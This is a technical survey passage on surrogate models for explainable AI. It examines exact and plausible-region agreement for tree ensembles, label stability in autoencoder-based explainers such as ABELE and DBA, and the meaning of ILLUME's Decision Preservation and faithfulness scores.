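A surrogate that matches the black box on every input also matches it on any neighbourhood, test set or shifted population. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) constructs such surrogates for random forests, each as a single decision tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* places these "faithful surrogates" at the opposite end of the spectrum from empirical surrogates.

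Exact agreement is possible because a forest compares each feature with a finite list of values. These values divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's decision is constant inside each box, so a tree that matches the forest in every box matches it on every input. Ten features with nine split values each produce 10¹⁰ boxes. The algorithm builds the smallest tree for a large region from the smallest trees for its parts, and stores each result for reuse. Finding the smallest matching tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a given forest. The algorithm's computing time grew exponentially with the number of features.

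The forests in the experiments were small, with ten trees of at most eight leaves each. The table shows average numbers of leaves.

| Data | Forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
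| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

For pulsars, the exact tree is shorter than the forest and easy to read, but the one for breast cancer is too large to read. Much of that size comes from regions of the input space that contain no training data, some of which represent impossible cases, such as pregnant men. The forest still makes decisions in those regions, and an exact copy must reproduce them.

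The last column gives the results after Vidal and colleagues remove every split that has training data on only one side. The trees shrink to 33 leaves on average, and average accuracy hardly changes, from .804 to .803, but the trees are no longer guaranteed to preserve every decision. For breast cancer, accuracy fell from .953 to .946, so at least 0.7% of test decisions must have changed. For diabetes, it rose from .746 to .750, so at least 0.4% must have changed. Accuracy stayed the same on the other four data sets, but some decisions may still have changed. The paper does not report the agreement rate, which would show whether any did.

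Even the exact tree reproduces only the forest's decisions, not how close the vote was. The method also needs the forest's split values, so people who can only query the model can't use it.

### Every plausible input

Some methods guarantee exact agreement on only part of the input space, which allows smaller models. They build on a technique that drops some of an ensemble's trees and reweights the rest. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) looks for the smallest reweighted ensemble that makes the original decision on every input. The search first finds the fewest trees that reproduce the original's decisions on a list of inputs, then looks for an input on which the two ensembles still disagree. It adds that input to the list and repeats both steps. Once a solver proves that no such input remains, the two ensembles agree everywhere.

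Yajima and Matsui (2026), in *PINE*, search for disagreements only among plausible inputs. They score each input by how unusual its combination of feature values is, and use a separate calibration sample to set the cut-off for plausibility. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 950th lowest score. A new input from the same population then has at least a 95% probability of falling in the plausible region, where the two ensembles always agree.

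In a two-feature example, a 30-tree ensemble shrank to 11 trees when agreement was required everywhere and to 4 when it was required only in the plausible region. On 12 public data sets, this restriction improved compression by up to 30% with comparable agreement. An ensemble of several trees may still be hard to read, but the same restriction could be applied to a single surrogate tree.

Unlike with a 95% agreement rate on held-out data, a user can tell from any new input's score whether the guarantee of exact agreement covers it. If the population shifts, the two models still agree inside the region, but more inputs may fall outside it.

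*PACE* (2026) also requires exact agreement only on plausible inputs, arguing that preserving decisions on others has little practical relevance. This is reasonable for implausible inputs such as a record of a pregnant man, but less so for a PHP function given to a network trained on Java, which is a real input even though it is unusual relative to the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes further restricting the comparison to inputs on which the original ensemble is confident. In the loan example, this would probably exclude applicants 6, 7 and 8, whose probabilities lie between .45 and .55. Surrogate A would then have perfect agreement, because it differs from the original model only on those three applicants.

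## Keeping the decision when an input is encoded and decoded

A latent space is a convenient source of plausible inputs when the inputs are photographs or sentences. An explanation method encodes the input x as z = E(x), decodes points near z, and runs the black box on the decoded inputs. It then trains a surrogate to predict the black box's decisions from the latent coordinates.

The black box receives only decoded inputs, so the surrogate imitates f(D(z)). At the starting point, this is the decision on the reconstruction x′ = D(E(x)), so the method needs label stability:

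f(x′) = f(x).

Vlassopoulos and colleagues call it "hopeless" to explain a decision boundary through an autoencoder that doesn't preserve the black box's decisions. Suppose a black box classifies a handwritten digit as a nine, but the reconstruction has a small gap in the loop and is classified as a four. The method would then explain why the digit is a four, and its counterfactual would show how to turn the digit into a nine, even though the black box had already classified the original as a nine.

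The label stability rate is the share of inputs whose reconstructions keep the black box's original decision. It measures how often the black box makes the same decision with and without an autoencoder in front of it. Measuring it requires two black-box queries per input and no surrogate. If a surrogate matches the black box on 97% of reconstructions, and 90% of reconstructions keep the original decision, then the surrogate's decision on the reconstruction matches the original decision for at least 87% of inputs.

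Like any agreement rate, label stability can be misleading when classes are unequal in size. If a black box finds tumours in 5% of scans, an autoencoder that erases every tumour could still have a label stability of 95%.

An input's label can change even when the reconstruction error is small. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves that when a method reconstructs a network's internal activations, the output error is at most L times the reconstruction error, where L limits how fast the output can change. The same argument applies to an input x and its reconstruction x′. If the black box's probability changes by at most L per unit of distance, the decision stays the same whenever the probability for x is more than L × ‖x − x′‖ from the threshold. With L = 2 and a reconstruction error of .1, any input with a probability above .7 stays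 above a threshold of .5. For deep networks, multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid L that may be far too large, so counting changed decisions directly is more practical.

### ABELE

ABELE, which Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) present in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, extends LORE to images. It uses an adversarial autoencoder, which has a third network called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell encoded images from random draws from a chosen distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Random latent points then tend to decode into believable images. ABELE explains an image as follows:

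1. The encoder converts the image to a few numbers: four for handwritten digits, eight for pictures of clothing and 16 for small colour photographs.
2. LORE's genetic algorithm generates neighbours of the resulting latent point.
3. The discriminator rejects unrealistic points. The decoder turns the rest into images, and the black box classifies them.
4. As in LORE, a decision tree learns to predict these classes and yields a rule for the decision and counterfactual rules, here in terms of latent coordinates.
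5. ABELE generates new latent points that satisfy the rules and decodes them. Points that satisfy the rule for the decision become exemplars, and points that satisfy a counterfactual rule become counter-exemplars.

The decoded images make the rules readable. For one handwritten nine, some exemplars looked very much like fours, but the network still classified them as nines because the top of the loop was closed. It classified a counter-exemplar with a gap there as a four. ABELE also produces a map of important pixels by subtracting each exemplar from the original image and taking the median difference at each pixel.

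Guidotti and colleagues measured fidelity as the agreement between the tree and the black box on the neighbours. ABELE had higher fidelity than LIME for random forests on all three image collections, while LIME was slightly better for neural networks. ABELE's fidelity varied much less from image to image. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that ABELE's surrogate is more faithful, but the neural network results do not support this as a general claim. The two methods also generate different neighbours, so their scores partly reflect how hard the black box is to imitate in each neighbourhood.

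This measure of fidelity leaves out the black box's decision on the original image. ABELE's tree could match the black box on every neighbour even if the reconstruction had changed class. A stricter test would compare the surrogate's class for the latent point with the black box's class for the original input, as *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) does. Guidotti and colleagues report the autoencoder's pixel error but not how often reconstruction preserves the black box's label. On test images, the root-mean-square error was 43.6 for digits and 45.1 for colour photographs, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Errors of that size could easily change some decisions.

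In another test, which does use the original decision, they hid the pixels that each method rated least important and counted how often the black box's decision stayed the same. On the colour photographs, ABELE's maps preserved the most decisions whether the hidden pixels became black, grey or white. On digits, ABELE was among the best with grey or white but did poorly with black, so the result depends partly on the colour of the mask.

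In *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, Russo, Metta and colleagues (2025) introduced POEM, a faster successor to ABELE. POEM computes ABELE explanations in advance and reuses them for similar images, which cut the average time for explaining a neural network's decision about a digit from 230 seconds to 15. Because ABELE's surrogate may not be perfectly faithful, POEM reuses an explanation only if the black box gives both images the same class, the new image's latent point lies within the stored neighbourhood, and both images' latent points follow the same path through the stored tree.

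These conditions still allow a tree that gives both images the same wrong class, because none of them compares the tree's class with the black box's. POEM provides some protection in a later step, where it discards any exemplar that the black box does not put in the original image's class, so a rule for the wrong class would produce few usable exemplars.

### Decision boundary approximation

ABELE samples around the image it explains. Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that explanations should depend only on the decision boundary, so they sample around the nearest boundary point instead. Their method, decision boundary approximation (DBA), uses a variational autoencoder, which is trained so that the latent points roughly follow a standard normal distribution. This makes the straight-line distance between two latent points a reasonable measure of how different their images are.

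Users choose the attributes they want the explanation to use, such as "smiling" or "blond", and label example images with them. For each attribute, a logistic regression learns to predict from a latent point whether the attribute is present. Its weights give the direction in latent space along which the attribute becomes more likely.

To explain an image, DBA first selects the nearest training images of the opposite class (up to 1,000 in the experiments). It draws a line in latent space from the original image to each one, decodes the midpoint and gets the black box's decision on it. The boundary must cross the half whose ends have different decisions, so DBA repeats the step on that half. Ten repetitions locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. DBA then keeps the crossing closest to the original image.

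The search depends on label stability. If the original image's reconstruction already belongs to the opposite class, both ends of each line have the same decision, and there may be no crossing to find. Even with a stable label, DBA finds only the nearest crossing on the lines it tries, so a closer part of the boundary may lie in another direction.

The second step is to sample around the crossing. Laugel and colleagues filled a ball around their boundary point, but this requires exponentially more points as the number of dimensions grows. DBA instead moves a fixed distance from the crossing in both directions along each attribute and takes 500 random weighted averages of the resulting points. Opposite moves partly cancel, so each sample tends to differ from the crossing in only a few attributes.

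Finally, the black box classifies the decoded samples, and a logistic regression learns to predict its decisions from the attributes. The weights of this linear surrogate are the explanation, and they indicate which combination of attribute changes would switch the decision fastest. DBA tries 28 sizes for the sampling region and keeps the one whose suggested direction reaches the boundary soonest.

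### Training the autoencoder to preserve decisions

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels, and a detail that covers few pixels may still determine the decision. Vlassopoulos and colleagues first tried penalizing the autoencoder during training for changing the black box's probabilities. This made the latent space less linear, which is a problem for a method that represents each attribute as a straight direction.

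They returned to ordinary training and changed only which version of the autoencoder they kept. After each pass through the training data, they calculated

probability change = (1/n) × Σ |c(x) − c(x′)|

on held-out images, where c is the black box's probability for one of the two classes. They kept the version with the smallest change. On artificial images of flowers, this raised label stability from 74% to 90%. On photographs of celebrities, the same procedure gave 91%.

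Their explanations do not use probabilities, but this selection rule does, so it effectively averages disagreement over all thresholds. Choosing the version with the fewest changed decisions at .5 would target label stability more directly. Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest using decisions when probabilities are unavailable.

Comparing probabilities before and after reconstruction reveals a problem that comparing only the labels misses. If reconstruction lowers a probability from .95 to .55, the decision stays the same, but the search for the boundary starts from an image much closer to it than the original. The resulting explanation could make the original decision seem closer to the boundary than it was.

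### Flowers with a known boundary

To check explanations against a known answer, Vlassopoulos and colleagues generated flower images from five parameters: petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width and colour. A flower belongs to class A if, roughly, the average of its petal length, petal width and colour is below .5 and the average of its petal length, petal width and sepal length is above .4. The true boundary therefore consists of two flat pieces.

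They trained a neural network on 4,000 images. It classified 98.75% of the test images correctly, so its boundary should be close to the true one. They then compared DBA with three other methods. The first is a variant of LIME that uses the same autoencoder and attributes as DBA but samples around the original image and fits the network's probabilities. The second, CEM-MAF, generates an altered image of the opposite class. The third is a global linear surrogate with access to the true parameters. The table gives averages over 50 test images.

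| Method | Fidelity | Distance to boundary | Similarity to nearest piece | Similarity to better-matching piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBA | 97.0% agreement | 0.6 | .858 | .925 |
| LIME variant | R² of 21.7% | 1.0 | .570 | .719 |
| CEM-MAF | – | 1.0 | .458 | .640 |
| Global surrogate | 73.6% agreement | 1.8 | .403 | .454 |

The distance column shows how far one must move through latent space in the suggested direction before the network changes its decision. Similarity compares the explanation's weights with those of the true boundary, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The last column compares each explanation with whichever piece of the boundary it matches better. This favors the explanations, but the nearest piece is not always the right target, because for some flowers crossing it does not change the class.

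The first two fidelity figures are not comparable. DBA's 97.0% measures agreement on decisions near the boundary, where guessing would give about 50%. LIME's 21.7% measures how well its surrogate fits the probabilities around the original image. Vlassopoulos and colleagues say it makes no sense to test one method on another's sample. They could still have reported the decision agreement of LIME's surrogate on its own sample, which would have put both figures on the same scale.

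The similarity scores are better evidence, because they compare both methods with the same true boundary. But they don't show whether DBA did better because it copied decisions or because it sampled near the boundary. A simpler version of the experiment helps separate these explanations. Vlassopoulos and colleagues removed the images, the neural network and the autoencoder, and explained the true rule directly from the five parameters. This rule returns only 0 or 1, so LIME also had to fit decisions. Similarity to the better-matching piece was .998 for DBA and .773 for LIME. The gap remained even though both methods copied decisions, which suggests most of it comes from where they sample.

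### Low probability fidelity with a good direction

The celebrity photographs gave a different result. The black box was a neural network that separated smiling women from everyone else, with 91.5% accuracy on test images. Across 30 photographs, DBA's agreement was 97.3% and the LIME variant's R² was 32.7%, but the average distances to the boundary were almost equal, at 2.0 and 2.1.

LIME's surrogate therefore found a useful direction even though it fitted the probabilities badly. Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that it may have approximated the boundary reasonably well without matching the probabilities precisely. For example, suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0 on one side of a boundary and 1 on the other, with sample points spread evenly over equal distances on both sides. The best-fitting straight line crosses .5 at the boundary and matches every decision, but its R² is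 only 75%. The LIME surrogate's R² of 32.7% is much lower, so it must also have missed other variation in the probabilities.

Low R² went with a poor direction on the flowers and a good one on the faces. Neither a low nor a high R² is enough to show whether an explanation points towards the boundary. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also used four tabular datasets to compare LIME and MAPLE with a version of DBA that has no autoencoder. MAPLE is a local linear method that uses a random forest to choose neighbouring training examples.

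| Data | LIME: R² | MAPLE: R² | DBA: distance | LIME: distance | MAPLE: distance | MAPLE: never reached boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 66.7% | 46.2% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 10.1% |
| Breast cancer | 79.1% | 84.4% | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.68 | 29.3% |
| Irregular heartbeat | 61.1% | 94.7% | 1.03 | 2.92 | 8.92 | 5.0% |
| Accents | 84.4% | 68.5% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0% |

On the heartbeat data, MAPLE had by far the highest R², but the distance to the decision boundary along its direction was about three times as long as along LIME's. On the breast cancer data, MAPLE's direction never reached the boundary in 29.3% of cases. The distances exclude every case in which any method failed to reach the boundary. MAPLE is meant to approximate probabilities near the input, not to find the boundary.

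The distance comparison favours DBA, however, because DBA chooses its sampling region by minimising that same distance, while LIME used its standard settings. This objection applies less to the flower similarities, because DBA did not use the true boundary to choose its settings.

The image experiments also leave out the hardest cases. Vlassopoulos and colleagues scored only 50 flowers and 30 faces, all with stable labels. Even with the improved autoencoder, about one test image in ten did not have a stable label. Those images were probably close to the boundary, and DBA had no usable explanation for them. The 97.0% agreement for flowers therefore applies only around images that DBA could explain. Users can at least identify the other images in advance by comparing f(x) with f(x′).

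### Label stability in newer methods

Some recent methods check the reconstruction, but few report a label stability rate. *PRISM* (2025) edits medical images with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. When the researchers passed original and reconstructed images through a classifier, its raw class scores barely changed. This is stronger evidence than unchanged decisions alone, except for images very close to the decision boundary.

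Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025) do not report such a check in *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*. Their method encodes a CT scan, changes its latent representation to lower the classifier's prediction, and decodes the result. For 77 scans that showed fluid around the lungs, the average prediction fell from .24 to .15. Some of that drop may come from encoding and decoding alone, and comparing the edited scans with unedited reconstructions would separate this from the effect of the edit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder introduces bias and that their method is not guaranteed to change only the features the classifier uses.

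*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) makes the check part of training. It explains models of time series, such as heart recordings, with an autoencoder that represents each series by a small number of active concepts. The autoencoder's training loss includes the squared difference between f(x) and f(x′), much like the penalty Vlassopoulos and colleagues abandoned.

The penalty helped here. On artificial data with known relevant features, removing it lowered the score for finding those features from .741 to .531. Deleting the concepts that the explanation identified as important also had less effect on the black box's output (1.31, down from 2.12). Removing any other single part of the loss did less damage on either measure. One possible reason the result differs from DBA's is that Oublal and colleagues match concepts to human descriptions with a method that does not require straight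 directions in latent space, so a less linear space may harm their method less.

Some black boxes return only a class. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) study text classifiers of this kind that are undocumented, and try to work out what their labels mean. They encode a sentence, add random noise and decode the result into a variant. For each sentence, they look for the largest amount of noise at which a chosen share of variants, such as 70%, keeps the original label. Sentences that tolerate more noise are better candidates for representing a label.

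The definition compares the variants' labels with the label of the original sentence, but the published pseudocode compares them with the label of its reconstruction. If encoding and decoding alone changes the label, the pseudocode could give a sentence a high noise tolerance because its variants consistently have the same wrong label as the reconstruction.

Du and colleagues tested how often decoded samples had the intended label, using 100 samples per label. The average rates were 86.6% for sentiment, 91.1% for emotion, 92.0% for attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, 95.5% for toxicity and 96.0% for spam. In a separate test on variants of the sentences chosen to represent each label, every variant kept its label. But the method chooses those sentences partly for their tolerance to noise, so the perfect score applies to unusually stable sentences.

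## Decision preservation as an ordering of distances in latent space

ABELE and DBA decode latent points so that the black box can classify them, which is why they depend on label stability. ILLUME, a method for tabular data that Piaggesi and colleagues present in *Explanations Go Linear*, has an encoder but no decoder. The black box classifies only original inputs, so label stability is not an issue. What matters instead is whether the encoder arranges the inputs so that a simple surrogate can imitate the black box. Piaggesi and colleagues score this arrangement with a measure they call Decision Preservation. (Capital letters mark the score, as opposed to the general aim.)

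### A separate linear map for each input

ILLUME produces an explanation in four steps:

1. A neural network, the meta-encoder, takes an input x and returns a grid of weights, W(x).
2. These weights turn the input into a latent point, z = W(x)x, so each latent coordinate is a weighted sum of the input's features. The experiments used between 2 and 32 coordinates.
3. A single surrogate for all inputs, either a logistic regression or a decision tree, learns to predict the black box's decisions from the latent points.
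4. ILLUME combines the surrogate's weights or rules with the input's own W(x) to express the explanation in the original features.

Suppose there are two latent coordinates, and the surrogate's log-odds of approval are 2z₁ − z₂. For one applicant, the meta-encoder returns z₁ = .5 × income − .3 × debt and z₂ = .4 × debt, so the log-odds are income − debt. For another, it returns z₁ = .1 × income − .6 × debt and z₂ = .3 × debt, so the log-odds are .2 × income − 1.5 × debt. The surrogate is the same for both applicants, but debt counts for more in the second explanation. If the surrogate is a decision tree, a latent rule such as "z₁ above .3" becomes a condition on a weighted sum of features. ILLUME then converts this condition into a range for each feature, holding the others fixed.

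Even when a map is linear for each input, its weights can misstate the effect of a small change, because the weights themselves can change with the input. For example, z = x² can be written as w(x) × x, with w(x) = x. At x = 3 the weight is 3, but z is rising at a rate of 6, so the weight understates the effect of a small change by half. ILLUME therefore penalises the difference between W(x) and the true rates of change. When this stability penalty was removed, a score for how similar the feature weights are for neighbouring inputs with the same decision fell from .959 to .863.

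### Training the latent space on features and outputs

The meta-encoder's training compares who is near whom in different spaces. For inputs i and j at distance d(i, j), the probability that i "chooses" j as its neighbour is

S(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)²) / Σ exp(−d(i, v)²),

where the sum runs over all inputs v other than i. Piaggesi and colleagues calculate these probabilities from the features, the black box's outputs, the latent points and the maps W. The main part of the training loss is

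KL(features ‖ latent points) + KL(latent points ‖ maps) + KL(outputs ‖ latent points).

The first term keeps inputs with similar features close together in latent space. The second gives similar maps to inputs that are close there, and the third brings together inputs with similar black-box outputs. Piaggesi and colleagues call using this third term "decision conditioning". The black-box output affects only the loss and is never an input to the meta-encoder, which might otherwise copy it into the latent point. Optional penalties discourage duplication among latent coordinates, and the user can limit how many features each coordinate uses.

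These aims can conflict. Two applicants with almost the same income and debt may be on opposite sides of the bank's decision boundary, so the distance between them in the latent space has to be a compromise between their similar features and their different outputs.

### Triplet accuracy

Decision Preservation is a form of triplet accuracy, a measure from research on drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) defines triplet accuracy as the percentage of sampled triples of points whose relative distances keep their order in the drawing. The paper averages five measurements because the triples are sampled at random. Triplet accuracy doesn't require class labels. It is still used, for example in *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026).

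Decision Preservation compares latent distances, ‖z_i − z_j‖, with distances between black-box outputs, ‖b(x_i) − b(x_j)‖, where b(x) is the black box's output for x. In each triple, one point usually serves as the anchor, and the test checks whether both distances pick the same one of the other two points as closer to it. Guessing would then score about .5. The lowest scores that Piaggesi and colleagues report are just above .5, which fits this version of the test.

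In the loan example, applicants 1, 6 and 8 have approval probabilities of .95, .55 and .45. Suppose an encoder places them on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3. The table shows which applicant is closer to each anchor, with the two distances in brackets.

| Anchor | Closer in latent space | Closer by probability | Closer by decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 6 (1 against 3) | 6 (.40 against .50) | 6 (0 against 1) |
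| Applicant 6 | 1 (1 against 2) | 8 (.10 against .40) | 1 (0 against 1) |
| Applicant 8 | 6 (2 against 3) | 6 (.10 against .50) | tie (1 against 1) |

Judged against the probabilities, the latent space gets two of the three orderings right, for a score of .67, but a surrogate that approves everyone below position 2 reproduces all three of the bank's decisions. The wrong ordering comes from applicant 6, whom the bank approved but whose probability is closer to that of applicant 8, whom it refused.

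Decision Preservation can also be high when a surrogate gets many decisions wrong. Suppose a black box's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a one-dimensional latent space reproduces them exactly, except that it reverses the order of inputs between .45 and .55. A surrogate that splits the coordinate at .5 gets all of those inputs wrong, so it agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs. Decision Preservation is still about .98, because most random triples compare points that are far apart. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* accordingly treats triplet accuracy as a measure of global structure and measures local structure separately, by how well a classifier can predict labels from the drawing.

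Unlike decision agreement, Decision Preservation can be calculated before any surrogate exists. This is convenient for ILLUME because the same latent space can serve a logistic regression or a tree. But the score does not measure whether the space is useful for explanation. A space whose only coordinate is the black box's probability would score a perfect 1, yet it would not explain why the probability is high.

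### Whether the score compares decisions or probabilities

Piaggesi and colleagues call b(x) the black box's decision, but they define it as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, typically a probability for each class. In their appendix, they refer to "black-box score vectors" when describing the distances used in training. This suggests that the Decision Preservation score also compares probabilities, and the results support this.

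If b(x) were only a class label, many triples would have no order to preserve. With two classes, the other two points are equally far from the anchor whenever they share a class. This happens in about half of triples when the classes are equally common, and more often when they are not. In the bank marketing data set, 89% of cases belong to one class, so about 81% of triples would be tied.

A latent space can match a tie only by luck. If half the tied triples counted as matches, no space could score above about .75 on a two-class problem. ILLUME scored .779 and .821 on breast cancer data, depending on the black box, so either the score used probabilities or it left out tied triples. The definition contains no rule for leaving any out.

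Despite its name, Decision Preservation is therefore probably closer to probability fidelity than to decision agreement. It is a loose form of probability fidelity because it checks only the order of distances. The training loss also compares probabilities, measuring the distance between outputs by the angle between their probability lists. On that scale, applicant 6 is about ten times closer to applicant 8 than to applicant 1. Decision conditioning therefore tends to pull applicants 6 and 8 together, although the surrogate has to separate them.

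### Results on real data

Piaggesi and colleagues compared ILLUME's latent space with alternatives on 18 real data sets. The black boxes were XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three widely used methods that combine many decision trees. The alternatives included an encoder that applies a single linear map to all inputs, and UMAP, a popular method for visualising data, which also has a supervised version that uses labels.

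| Latent space | With decision conditioning or labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | .700 | .635 |
| Single linear map | .670 | .634 |
| UMAP | .666 | .597 |

Without decision conditioning, ILLUME's individual maps gave almost no advantage over a single linear map, and with it the advantage was .03. Guessing scores about .5, so a score of .700 is only 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect ordering.

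These figures are also favourable, because each averages the best scores on each data set. The appendix reports two of the black boxes separately. Averaged over the 18 data sets, ILLUME scored .670 for LightGBM and .677 for XGBoost, against .649 and .656 for the single linear map.

The appendix also shows how well surrogates trained in each space reproduced the black box's decisions, measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. These results help check whether a better Decision Preservation score leads to better decisions. Across 18 data sets and two black boxes, conditioning ILLUME raised Decision Preservation in 34 of 36 comparisons. The macro-F1 of the logistic regression rose in 25, stayed the same in four and fell in seven.

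So the two usually improve together, but the size of one improvement is a poor guide to the size of the other. With LightGBM as the black box, conditioning had these effects on two data sets:

| Data | Decision Preservation | Surrogate's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | .613 → .743 | .919 → .920 |
| Customer churn | .542 → .610 | .650 → .875 |

The gain in Decision Preservation was almost twice as large on the credit data, but there were hardly any more decisions to recover. On the ionosphere radar data, the space with the lowest Decision Preservation (.586) even had the highest macro-F1 (.934). That result comes from only about 70 test inputs, so a few decisions could reverse it. If each figure is the best over several settings, as in the main results, the two scores for a data set may also come from different versions of the latent space.

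### Decision conditioning and faithfulness

Decision conditioning had a larger effect on what Piaggesi and colleagues call faithfulness. For each pair of inputs, they measure how much the explanations differ and how much the black box's predictions differ, then calculate the rank correlation between the two. With a logistic surrogate, ILLUME's faithfulness was .656 with conditioning and .397 without. The difference was smaller for rules from a decision tree, which scored .658 with conditioning and .578 without.

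Part of the improvement is to be expected. Conditioning trains the latent space to put inputs with similar outputs close together, and the loss also gives nearby inputs similar maps. Their explanations then tend to be similar, which raises the faithfulness score.

The faithfulness score is a weak indicator of decision agreement. On fetal heart-rate monitoring data, with LightGBM as the black box, faithfulness was .741 with conditioning and .357 without, but the surrogates matched 99.8% and 99.5% of the black box's decisions, respectively, a difference of one test input in about 426.

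Faithfulness in this sense also doesn't require the explanation to name the right features. A method could put all the weight on age when the predicted probability is 0, gradually shift it to shoe size as the probability rises, and put all of it on shoe size at 1. Similar predictions would always get similar explanations, so the method could score a perfect 1 on any black box, including one that uses neither feature.

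### Tests with known explanations

Testing whether explanations are correct requires a classifier whose basis for each decision is known. Piaggesi and colleagues generated such classifiers with the SENECA framework, sometimes adding features that have no effect on the decision. They scored feature weights by their cosine similarity to the true weights, which is 1 when the two sets point in the same direction, and rules by how close their limits were to the true limits. The table gives ILLUME's results, where agreement is the share of decisions that its surrogate reproduced.

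| Relevant + irrelevant features | Weights: agreement | Weights: correctness | Rules: agreement | Rules: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 87.6% | .588 | 71.6% | .531 |
| 8 + 0 | 79.9% | .476 | 74.4% | .339 |
| 16 + 0 | 78.6% | .181 | 73.3% | .240 |
| 16 + 16 | 77.5% | .133 | 71.9% | .200 |
| 16 + 48 | 73.3% | .077 | 70.3% | .166 |

On the weights task, going from 8 relevant features to 16 lowered agreement by only 1.3 points but cut correctness by more than half. For rules, going from 4 features to 8 raised agreement and lowered correctness. Readers therefore can't infer how correct an explanation is from an agreement rate of 78% or 74%.

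Each row uses different classifiers, so the results don't show that agreement and correctness are unrelated. The scale of the correctness score also changes with the number of features. Two random sets of weights typically have a cosine similarity of about .5 in absolute value with four features and .25 with 16, which may explain part of the fall from .588 to .181.

Comparing methods on the same task avoids this problem, and agreement and correctness then mostly rise together. With four features, a logistic regression on the original features had 78.3% agreement and a correctness of .275, both far below ILLUME's. The same was true with eight features (73.2% and .217). Small differences in agreement were less informative. With 64 features, the logistic regression had higher agreement than ILLUME (75.8% against 73.3%) but almost equal correctness (.080 against .077).

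In a second set of tests, Piaggesi and colleagues kept the number of features at four. They trained tree ensembles on three artificial data sets whose features earlier research had ranked by importance, and turned each ranking into a set of weights. The table shows ILLUME's results with LightGBM as the black box.

| Data | Agreement | Correctness of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 98.6% | .998 |
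| Three classes | 92.3% | .139 |
| Eight classes | 81.7% | .210 |

The surrogate for the three-class data matched the black box more often than the one for the eight-class data, but its weights were less correct. The number of features can't account for this. But the test applies one set of weights to every input, and a correct explanation of a single decision may differ from the overall ranking. The black box may also have learned to use the features differently from the formula that generated the data. These results are weaker evidence than those from SENECA, where the classifier being explained is known.

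On the SENECA tests for feature weights, decision conditioning made little difference to correctness, which was .588 with conditioning and .603 without it for four features, and .476 and .479 for eight. The large gain in faithfulness on real data therefore doesn't show that conditioning makes feature weights more correct. For rules, conditioning raised correctness from .318 to .339 with eight features and from .128 to .166 with 64.

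### When the surrogate and the black box disagree

Piaggesi and colleagues treat an explanation as valid only if the surrogate makes the same decision as the black box for that input. When it doesn't, ILLUME looks for the nearest latent point of another input that gets the same black-box decision and that the surrogate classifies correctly. In the main description of the method, ILLUME then uses that neighbour's explanation. This explanation matches the black box's decision but gives the reasons for a different input, so an applicant with no debt could receive an explanation based on how the surrogate treats a neighbour with a large debt.

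The appendix describes a milder correction, which moves the latent point only part of the way towards the neighbour's. The move has two parts, one towards the neighbour's map and one towards its feature values. ILLUME tries different fractions of each and picks the pair with the smallest sum among those that restore the right decision.

Suppose the bank approves an applicant, but the surrogate's log-odds are −.2, which means refusal. Adopting the neighbour's map would add .3, and adopting its feature values would add .5. Moving 40% of the way towards the neighbour's feature values adds .2 and reaches the threshold, while changing the map alone would require moving 67% of the way towards the neighbour's map. ILLUME therefore mainly changes the feature values and leaves the map almost unchanged.

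This creates a problem for feature weights, because the published formula calculates them from the corrected map alone. In the example, the map hardly changes, so the weights hardly change either, and the applicant's features still add up to a refusal. The .2 that turns it into an approval is a separate constant, not assigned to any feature. With rules, ILLUME shifts the limits to include the correction, so the rule matches the decision.

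The fallback can affect many explanations. On wine-quality data with LightGBM as the black box, the logistic surrogate matched between 64% and 72% of decisions, depending on the settings, so roughly three in ten explanations needed correcting. In the SENECA test of feature weights with 64 features, 27% needed correcting. After the correction, agreement is 100% by construction, so only the agreement before the fallback is useful for comparing methods.

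## Comparing explanation methods by decision agreement

Even with fallbacks switched off, methods are hard to compare because papers use "fidelity" for different quantities. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. One group consists of measures that compare a surrogate's output with the black box's. They come from 34 publications, the oldest from 1995, and include accuracy, F1, squared error, correlation and KL divergence, among others. Some are averaged over a whole data set and others over real or artificial neighbours of one input. The review counts only papers that propose such measures, so the number that use them must be much larger. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the field has no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity.

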